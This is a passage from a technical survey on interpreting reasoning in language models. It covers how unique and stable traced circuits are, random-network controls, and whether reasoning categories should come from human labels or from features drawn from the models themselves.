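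To connect that gain to a mechanism, the researcher could trace the deduction circuit in the trained model and reset only that circuit's parameters to their original values. If the extra induction gain disappeared, changes in the deduction circuit would have helped produce it, but if it remained, it would have come from changes elsewhere in the model.

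## Checking that the method did not produce the result

Most of the circuit studies described so far traced one circuit per task. If a second search on the same task would find a very different circuit, a difference between the circuits for deduction and analogy may come from the search rather than the model.

### Why a working circuit need not be the only one

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about statistical errors in explaining neural networks, gives a small example in which different circuits produce the same output. A system has an input X, which is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. A researcher who keeps A and sets B to 0 still gets the right output every time. Keeping only B also works, as does keeping both. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't single out one circuit, because A alone and B alone are the same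 size.

In this example, another intervention shows which circuit is correct. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the full system outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the result of every such intervention. In a large model, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

A language model allows many more alternatives, because its components all add to the same residual stream. Suppose four connections push the model towards the right answer by 3, 1, 2 and 2 units, and it needs 4 units to choose that answer. Either the first two or the last two are enough, although the two pairs share no connections. With 30 connections, there are more than 155 million ways to choose 15.

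### Two circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such alternatives in GPT-2 Small. Their method gives each connection between components an adjustable score. It trains these scores, while keeping the model's weights fixed, to find a small set of connections that can do the task. After finding one circuit, they search again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

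For the name task ("Maya and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to"), they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the repeated one 100% of the time. The circuits shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections found in either one (4.1%). Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 (1.9%).

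They repeated the search on seven sets of grammar problems and a coding task. For comparison, they also ran pairs of searches that differed only in their random starting points:

| Type of search | Overlap between the two circuits, nine tasks | Accuracy of each circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for reusing connections | 4.1–11.0% | 91–100% |
| Different random starts, no penalty | 18.5–26.4% | 97–100% |

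The second row better represents ordinary studies, in which researchers don't try to find circuits that differ. Even so, the circuits from two ordinary searches on one task shared only about a fifth of their connections. Pythia-160M also had many low-overlap circuits, though they averaged only 80% accuracy on the name task.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has many competing mechanisms, all active while the model runs normally. But their results suggest that the circuits share a few important connections. Across 20 searches on the name task, the same 11 connections appeared in every circuit. These made up only 0.15% of all the connections found, yet they scored above 90% on their own. Three of them, which form a path through a single attention head, scored 86.7%.

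Removing any one of these three from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. The researchers found good circuits without the three only when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. They take this as evidence that no connection is indispensable. The 20 circuits may also share one small mechanism, which the overlap score would not show because it counts every connection equally.

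The second circuit doesn't seem to work as an independent backup either. Removing the first circuit from the full model leaves 93% of the second one's connections in place, but accuracy falls to 46%. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with what remains of the second circuit.

The low overlaps were calculated from connections, whereas many studies of reasoning compare attention heads or neurons. When Chen and colleagues compared components instead, the two name circuits overlapped by 64%. This isn't strong evidence of similarity, because each circuit included about 70% of the components, and random sets of that size would overlap by about 54%.

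The paper also offers a proof that low-overlap circuits exist. According to the proof, if there are enough possible sets of connections, two very different sets must have nearly the same total effect. The proof assumes that each connection's effect simply adds to the others', that the model prefers its answer by a clear margin, and that the reduced circuits' outputs stay close to the full model's. Because it assumes this closeness, it doesn't explain why a small circuit would work.

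### Searching the same task twice

If one task can have several circuits with little overlap, low overlap between two tasks is weak evidence that they use different mechanisms. Before comparing formats or types of reasoning, a researcher therefore needs to search the same problems twice. Suppose she finds circuits of 100 heads each, with these invented results:

| Circuits compared | Unstable search | Stable search |
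|---|---|---|
| Deduction, searched twice | 33 heads shared, overlap 0.20 | 82 heads shared, overlap 0.69 |
| Deduction and analogy | 30 heads shared, overlap 0.18 | 30 heads shared, overlap 0.18 |

The overlap between the deduction and analogy circuits is 0.18 in both columns. With the unstable search, two deduction circuits overlap about as little, so the result gives no reason to think that the mechanisms differ. It doesn't show that they are the same either, because an unstable search lowers every overlap. With the stable search, two deduction circuits have an overlap of 0.69, so the drop to 0.18 needs an explanation.

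Real circuit searches can be unstable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated searches in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were the name task, subject-verb agreement and completing a year. The average overlap between the circuits they found was 0.56 when they drew new random samples from the same examples and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

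Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. In one comparison on the year task, a circuit of 10 connections shared only 3 with a circuit of 28, an overlap of 0.09. Some of the instability may come from circuits that reproduce the full model's behavior poorly. On the name task, all seven circuits from the instruction-trained Llama gave different answers from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

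Instability in the search is less likely to explain a consistent pattern across many tasks, such as the larger overlap within domains than between them in the study of 46 tasks. Random variation would tend to lower both overlaps, not create a gap between them.

Testing whether one task's circuit can do another task, as Hanna and colleagues did, is more informative than measuring how much their circuits overlap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) traced 75 circuits for copying a word in five Pythia models. Given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model had to continue with D. The conditions differed only in how common the words were in the model's training data.

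Circuits for rare words were larger and contained different connections, but these differences don't necessarily mean that rare words have a special mechanism. The connections found for one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six models where ablation had already shown that the rules used different components, the tests detected the difference. A study that finds one shared mechanism for deduction and induction needs a similar check, because an insensitive test would give the same result even if the mechanisms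 differed.

They also found that a common way of testing circuits can be misleading. Some studies keep every outgoing connection from each selected component, including those the search had rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### When several algorithms fit

Different circuits might still run the same algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the algorithm is unique. It applied the statistical concept of identifiability to explanations of networks. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence can determine it uniquely.

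One of their networks computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm could check that at least one input is true and that the two inputs aren't both true. Or it could check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit.

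In one network, researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. On average, they could interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates in 536 different ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched each algorithm's steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 matches in total.

The experiment used tiny networks, so it doesn't prove that the same is true of language models. Larger networks in the experiment had many more explanations, but training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. A language model is much larger and trained on far more tasks, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

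Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, give a general proof about a method called causal abstraction. In this method, the researcher proposes an algorithm and a map from the model's activations to the algorithm's variables. For the name task, the algorithm might have one variable recording whether the first or second person is the giver. The researcher takes the part of the activations that represents this variable on one prompt and patches it into another. If the algorithm is right, the model's answer should change as the algorithm predicts.

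The proof shows that if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, given these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Some state of each layer can produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

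The activations still contain the whole input, so a complicated map can itself carry out the algorithm. The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

In practice, a complicated map made the name algorithm fit Pythia models with random weights perfectly, even though these models couldn't do the task. With linear maps, the fit followed the real model's progress during training more closely. The complicated map also failed when the researchers tested it on names they hadn't used to fit it.

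Allowing only linear maps therefore helps, but it assumes that models store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, while Sutter and colleagues cite what they consider strong evidence of non-linear storage for some concepts. Linear maps can also pick out spurious pathways, such as one in *Parasite Features* (2026) through which a subject's gender seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

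### Explanations of a dead salmon

Researchers can catch such errors by testing a method on an untrained network, because any explanation of the network's "reasoning" must be wrong. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a similar test in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations.

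The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 500 of 10,000 inactive places will look active.

The paper lists earlier studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods all produced plausible explanations of random networks. It also reports a new experiment with BERT, an older language model. At every layer, probes distinguished positive from negative film reviews better than chance, but not significantly better than probes of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still passes on information about the words in a review, and the probe can use it.

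Correcting for the number of tests wouldn't solve this problem, because the probes can predict the labels. Their success doesn't show that the model learned to compute what they detect. For example, one probe distinguished deduction, induction and abduction perfectly when each came from its own dataset, but a similar probe might also work on an untrained model.

Some findings pass this test. For example, probes for the latitude and longitude of places worked better on the final layers of Pythia-160M than on copies of the model with the same word vectors but random weights in the later layers.

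The paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. For a deduction circuit, one question might be how the model will answer a new syllogism when a particular head is disabled. The researchers would then report how uncertain their best explanation is and any others that fit equally well.

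### What makes a result more convincing

Circuits may still be useful, because a researcher may not need a unique one to compare types of reasoning. If disabling some components harms deduction but not analogy, that finding holds even if another circuit could do deduction in isolation. If disabling them causes no harm, the result is harder to interpret, because other components may have taken over.

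Testing predictions on new problems is the best protection against an explanation that fits only the original data. A researcher could trace a deduction circuit on syllogisms, then predict which errors the model will make on logic puzzles when she disables part of that circuit. If several candidate circuits lead to the same successful prediction, she can rely on it without choosing between them. If they lead to different predictions, she can next run an experiment on a case where the predictions differ.

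Finding the same four groups of heads in the deduction circuits of both Mistral and Gemma is more convincing than finding them in one model. Makou and colleagues cite Tigges and colleagues, who found that the algorithm for the name task stayed stable across Pythia models and during training, even as individual components changed. But the same method can produce the same error in every model, so the comparison should include a network with random weights.

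Researchers can use weak models, such as the GPT-2 baseline in the study of 46 tasks, to check whether a pattern appears even when the model can't solve the problems. If the pattern is missing from both untrained and weak models, training probably produced it, but the researcher still has to show that it is related to reasoning.

### A checklist for reading a "reasoning circuit" paper

1. How much do the circuits overlap when the researchers search the same task again with new examples, random starts and reasonable changes of settings?
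2. Are the circuits for different tasks the same size, and do they consist of the same kind of part (heads, neurons or connections)?
3. Can each circuit do the other task when the researchers keep only the connections they selected?
4. Does the method give a similar result for an untrained network or a model that can't do the task?
5. Can the method detect two mechanisms in a model known to have them?
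6. Did the researchers predict the effects of interventions on problems they hadn't used to find the circuit?
7. Could format, vocabulary or difficulty explain the difference between the types of reasoning?
8. Which other circuits or algorithms fit the evidence equally well, and would they change the conclusion?

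## Choosing between inherited categories and categories drawn from the model

Most of the studies so far began with a human label, such as "deduction", and looked for parts of a model that fit it. This search can show that the label fits badly but is unlikely to find a category nobody has thought of. Researchers could instead group the model's activity first and name the groups afterwards.

### The case for new words

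In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. On this view, some concepts belong only to people, some belong only to machines, and even those that seem shared probably differ on close inspection. One of their examples is the chess program AlphaZero. Earlier researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from it and taught them to four top grandmasters.

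Hewitt and colleagues also think researchers are biased towards finding human concepts. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" whose activity correlated with how positive or negative a text was. Hewitt and colleagues would write the neuron's concept as "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. The name "deduction circuit" could also mislead. Someone who knew only the name of the syllogism circuit in GPT-2 Medium would expect the model to treat "some A are B" and "some B are A" alike, which it doesn't.

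Their solution is to invent words. To demonstrate this, they added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google. They trained only the vector for each new word and left the rest of the model unchanged. The training data consisted of prompts containing the word, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. They tried three words:

- The first replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met the limits with the ordinary word but often did with the new one.
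- The second asked for a different response. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. The new word made its guesses much more varied.
- The third stood for whatever Gemma itself considers a good response. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, then used the highest-scoring as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Answers to requests for "extremely good" responses, using the new word, later got an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good".

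The first two words convey human concepts to the model, so only the third could reveal one of the model's own concepts. To find out what the third word meant, the researchers still had to read the answers and describe them in ordinary English. When the request was for a tiramisu recipe, the "good" answer was effusive and the "not good" answer was a refusal to give one.

None of the words identifies a mechanism. A researcher could train a word for "answer by deduction" in the same way, and it might work even if the model has no separate machinery for deduction.

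Similar doubts predate current language models. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, called it a misconception that neural networks learn human concepts by accident. They gave three main reasons. Some training methods deliberately spread information over many neurons. Removing a neuron that seems to represent wings barely affects how a network classifies birds. And people share concepts partly because they need to communicate, and networks had no such need.

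These reasons apply less well to language models. Researchers have since found small sets of attention heads whose removal destroys an ability, such as the six "function induction" heads in Gemma-2-9B. Language models also learn from text that people wrote to communicate, so tracking the writers' concepts should help the models predict the next word.

However, in their review *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) write that layers, heads and activation patterns "do not map cleanly onto cognitive constructs", and give analogical mapping as one example. They recommend following up any similarity in behaviour with ablations and other interventions.

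### What supporters of the old labels can answer

On one view, capable systems will come to share our concepts because they learn about the same world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi provide part of the argument, which is that the world has regularities, the training data reflects them, and a model can generalise only if it captures some of them. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms such a model learns, and argue that mechanistic interpretability (the study of models' internal mechanisms) can succeed only if they can.

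This conjecture is weaker than convergence, because people can understand a concept they didn't already have. The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts, but they needed lessons. Hewitt and colleagues also expect models that surpass people to have more concepts that people lack, so they reject the idea that larger models will close the gap.

To test convergence, a researcher could give the same matched problems to a series of increasingly capable models. If the models are converging on the inherited types, reasoning type should become a better predictor of which components they use, relative to format or content domain. If Hewitt and colleagues are right, reasoning type might become a better predictor at first and then a worse one as models surpass people. The models should also be trained on different data. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models that Yang and colleagues tested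 had the same three kinds of head for sameness rules, but they probably learned from much of the same text.

Another answer is that the old labels were meant to describe the problem being solved, not the parts that solve it. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, compare explaining how birds fly through the principles of aerodynamics with explaining it through feathers, muscles and bones. Logic could likewise be the right account of the problem a model solves, at what Marr called the computational level, even if nothing inside the model resembles a rule of logic. They point out that developers train these networks on language, computer code and mathematics, so the networks learn, in part, to approximate these symbolic systems.

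On this view, a label such as "deduction" has to predict behaviour but doesn't have to match a separate circuit. If a model is approximating deduction, an argument's validity should predict the model's answers even after researchers control for wording, word frequency and the plausibility of the conclusion. Most of the base models that Chan and colleagues tested would fail this test, since they usually completed invalid arguments as readily as valid ones. For those models, "deduction" poorly describes even what they compute. Griffiths and colleagues also accept that a claim about the algorithm needs further evidence about how a network produces its behaviour.

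The last answer is that every search needs some vocabulary to start with. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that no method is free of assumptions about the data. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is based on the assumptions that a model stores features as directions and that only a few are active at once. If those assumptions are wrong, the features it finds may be misleading.

This justifies starting with "deduction" but not keeping it regardless of the results. Supporters would need to show that evidence can change the labels. For example, two teams could start with different lists of categories, revise them using the same experiments, and see whether they end up with similar lists. If each team finished with roughly the list it started with, the teams would have learned little about the model from the experiments.

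### Steering habits seen in written reasoning

Some researchers have taken their categories from what models write. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They read 100 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and 100 by GPT-4o and listed six behaviours: restating the task, deduction, adding knowledge, testing examples, expressing uncertainty and backtracking (abandoning one approach for another).

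GPT-4o then labelled the solutions of smaller models trained to imitate R1. These models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per problem, compared with 14.4 for ordinary models. They backtracked and expressed uncertainty more often, but used a similar share of their sentences for deduction.

For each behaviour, the researchers built a steering vector from the relevant passages, including the token just before each one, and used attribution patching to choose a layer. They then added or subtracted the vector on 50 new problems. In all three models, adding the backtracking vector increased backtracking and subtracting it reduced it. The vectors for uncertainty and example testing worked the same way.

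Deduction was the only inherited reasoning type on the researchers' list. They left it out of the steering experiment because they considered it fundamental to any language model.

Their labels also don't match the philosophical ones. In one example, R1 works on a riddle about something with cities but no houses, forests but no trees, and rivers but no water. GPT-4o labelled the sentence beginning "A map fits this description" as deduction, although choosing the answer that best accounts for the clues is closer to abduction. It labelled R1's rejected guess, a city without residential buildings, as example testing, but proposing and rejecting explanations is also part of abduction.

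The results show that the vectors change how often a kind of passage appears, but not that the model is reasoning differently. A vector that made the model write "Wait" more often could raise the backtracking score even if the model kept using the same approach. Shah and colleagues warn more generally that written reasoning can misrepresent what determined the answer. A better test would check whether the model switches methods after "Wait" and whether that affects its final answer.

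### Letting the model supply the groups

In a second study, much the same team stopped choosing the behaviours themselves. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, derived a list of categories from each of nine thinking models:

1. They used 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects such as law, physics and medicine. The models' solutions came to 430,122 sentences.
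2. They averaged the model's activations over each sentence, at six different layers.
3. They trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct these averages. Each had only 5 to 50 features, and at most three could be active for a sentence.
4. For each feature, the language model o4-mini read up to 200 of the sentences that activated it and wrote a title and description.
5. Another language model judged whether the descriptions identified the right sentences, fitted them well and differed from one another. The researchers used these scores to choose a layer and a number of features.

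The scores rose with the number of features, but more slowly after about 10 to 20, and the final lists had 5 to 15 categories. The number of categories was therefore partly the researchers' choice. Williams and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders often split one feature into several when the settings change, and that researchers have no principled way to decide which version is right.

These are some of the categories from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1:

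| Category | What the sentences do | Closest inherited type |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic transformation | Rearrange an equation | Deduction |
| Intermediate legal conclusions | State what follows from the facts of a case | Deduction |
| Proposing possible explanations | Suggest what might cause something | Abduction |
| Suggesting possibilities | Offer alternative answers or interpretations | Abduction |
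| Reevaluation signals | Interrupt with "Wait, but" | None |
| Problem restatement | Say what the question asks | None |

The matches in the last column are approximate. Deduction seems to split by subject, while hypothesis generation splits into two kinds. No category on this model's list corresponds to induction or analogy, but that could reflect the benchmark rather than the model, since few MMLU-Pro questions require finding a rule from examples or comparing two situations.

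### Human labels return with the names

The autoencoder produces numbered features that still have to be interpreted. Because o4-mini was instructed to give the "precise cognitive function" of the sentences, it was likely to describe a function even if a feature mainly tracked a topic.

A human annotator who named 15 features of another model without seeing o4-mini's titles often named them by subject matter instead. Eight of the names matched, six matched partly and one didn't. In one of the partial matches, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" and o4-mini wrote "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues preferred the functional names and counted 14 of the 15 as full or partial agreement. But choosing between those two names means choosing whether to divide the model by content domain or by kind of reasoning. A researcher could find out which name is better by testing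 the feature on economics formulas and on physics sentences without formulas.

The prompt also had an optional place for five example categories. Many of o4-mini's descriptions end by excluding the same things, including plans, assumptions, definitions, uncertainty and hypotheses. If these were the examples, o4-mini was describing each new group partly by contrast with familiar categories.

The evidence that the features are stable is also weaker than it looks. The researchers retrained one autoencoder five times and paired the features from each run. On average, 93.3% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7, which they counted as a match. But they report that the vectors for different features within a single autoencoder usually had cosine similarities near 1. If so, two features with different meanings could easily pass the 0.7 threshold. Pairing the features at random would show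 how many matches to expect if the features were not stable.

### Testing the categories by building a hybrid

The categories could be useful for controlling a model, whatever they are called. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by trying to make each base model behave like its thinking counterpart. They found the places in the thinking model's solutions where the base model would have written a different token, and sorted these places by category. They then trained one steering vector per category to push the base model towards the thinking model's token.

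In the hybrid, the base model writes the text. Whenever the two models disagree about the next token, the thinking model's strongest feature determines which vector to add. The researchers measured how much of the difference in accuracy this removed:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

Some of the thinking models had learned by reinforcement learning and others by imitating R1's solutions. These are results on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems:

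| Thinking model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Imitation | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for models trained by imitation, but that average seems to include a model trained both ways. For the four models trained only by imitation, the average is about 8%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation also changes the abilities themselves. They acknowledge that the low figures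 could instead mean their method found poor vectors for the models trained by imitation. In one such model, with 14 billion parameters, two categories, problem restatement and "metacognitive markers", accounted for 99% of the steering on MATH500.

For two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the researchers also deliberately impaired the hybrid. It normally recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets. Choosing a category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and using random vectors made the hybrid worse than the base model. The vectors evidently have different effects, so it matters which one the hybrid uses.

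This doesn't show that these categories are better than others. The researchers could divide the same places into groups of the same size using the inherited types, the problem's subject or an arbitrary rule, and train new vectors for each set. If the arbitrary groups recovered nearly as much of the gap, the benefit would come from having several trained vectors and frequent guidance from the thinking model. The test should also include problems outside mathematics, since the researchers acknowledge that their categories are biased towards it.

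### Where each kind of category works better

Neither kind of category has a clear advantage for prediction yet, because no one seems to have tested both on the same new tasks. The study of 46 tasks came close when it grouped tasks by the neurons they share, but it compared those groups with content domains, not reasoning types.

For controlling a model, categories drawn from models have better evidence than inherited ones. Using the wrong category made the hybrid much worse, whereas Wang and Lei's vectors for deduction, induction and abduction all improved mathematical problem-solving by about the same amount. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Wang and Lei didn't train their vectors to reproduce another model's solutions.

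Inherited labels are much easier to communicate than categories drawn from a model. Someone who knows what deduction is can write a new deductive problem and use it to test another team's claim. One of the lists from the hybrid study includes both "Performing Calculation Steps" and "Calculation Steps". The first covers announcements such as "Now, perform the multiplication", and the second covers the arithmetic itself. This could be a real division in the model, but few readers would guess it from the names. Each model also has its own list, so a result about one model's category may have no counterpart in another. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word succeeds only if it is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative, and many of the categories drawn from models haven't yet met that standard.

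### Revising the labels by fixed rules

A researcher can start with the inherited categories, which make it easy to design problems, and later revise them using rules she wrote down before seeing the results.

Suppose she starts with "deduction" as a label for two tasks, syllogisms and rankings such as "Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Cal". She adds a task that needs no chain of premises, which is to say which of two prices is higher. She finds the important components for each task and disables them, with these invented losses in accuracy:

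| Components disabled | Syllogisms | Rankings | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| For syllogisms | 34 points | 4 points | 3 points |
| For rankings | 5 points | 31 points | 28 points |
| For prices | 4 points | 27 points | 30 points |

Her rules might be:

- **Split** a label if disabling either task's components does less than a quarter as much damage to the other task as to its own.
- **Merge** two tasks if the damage to the other task is more than three-quarters as great, in both directions.
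- **Drop** a label from claims about mechanisms if it doesn't improve predictions about new tasks once she knows their format, content domain and difficulty.
- **Add** a label if a group drawn from the model's activity predicts new tasks better than any existing one. Give it a neutral name, such as "group 7", until further tests show what it does.

Here she would group ranking problems with price problems, perhaps as "comparing quantities", and put syllogisms in a separate category. "Deduction" would still correctly describe the reasoning that the ranking problems require, but not how this model solves them.

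The cutoffs of a quarter and three-quarters are arbitrary, so she should check that nearby values give the same groups. She also needs an unrelated task, such as completing a common phrase, as a baseline. She should then test the revised labels on new problems. If rankings and prices share a mechanism for comparing quantities, disabling the components for either should also stop the model from judging which of two dates is later. If it doesn't, "comparing quantities" is too broad a name for the mechanism she found.
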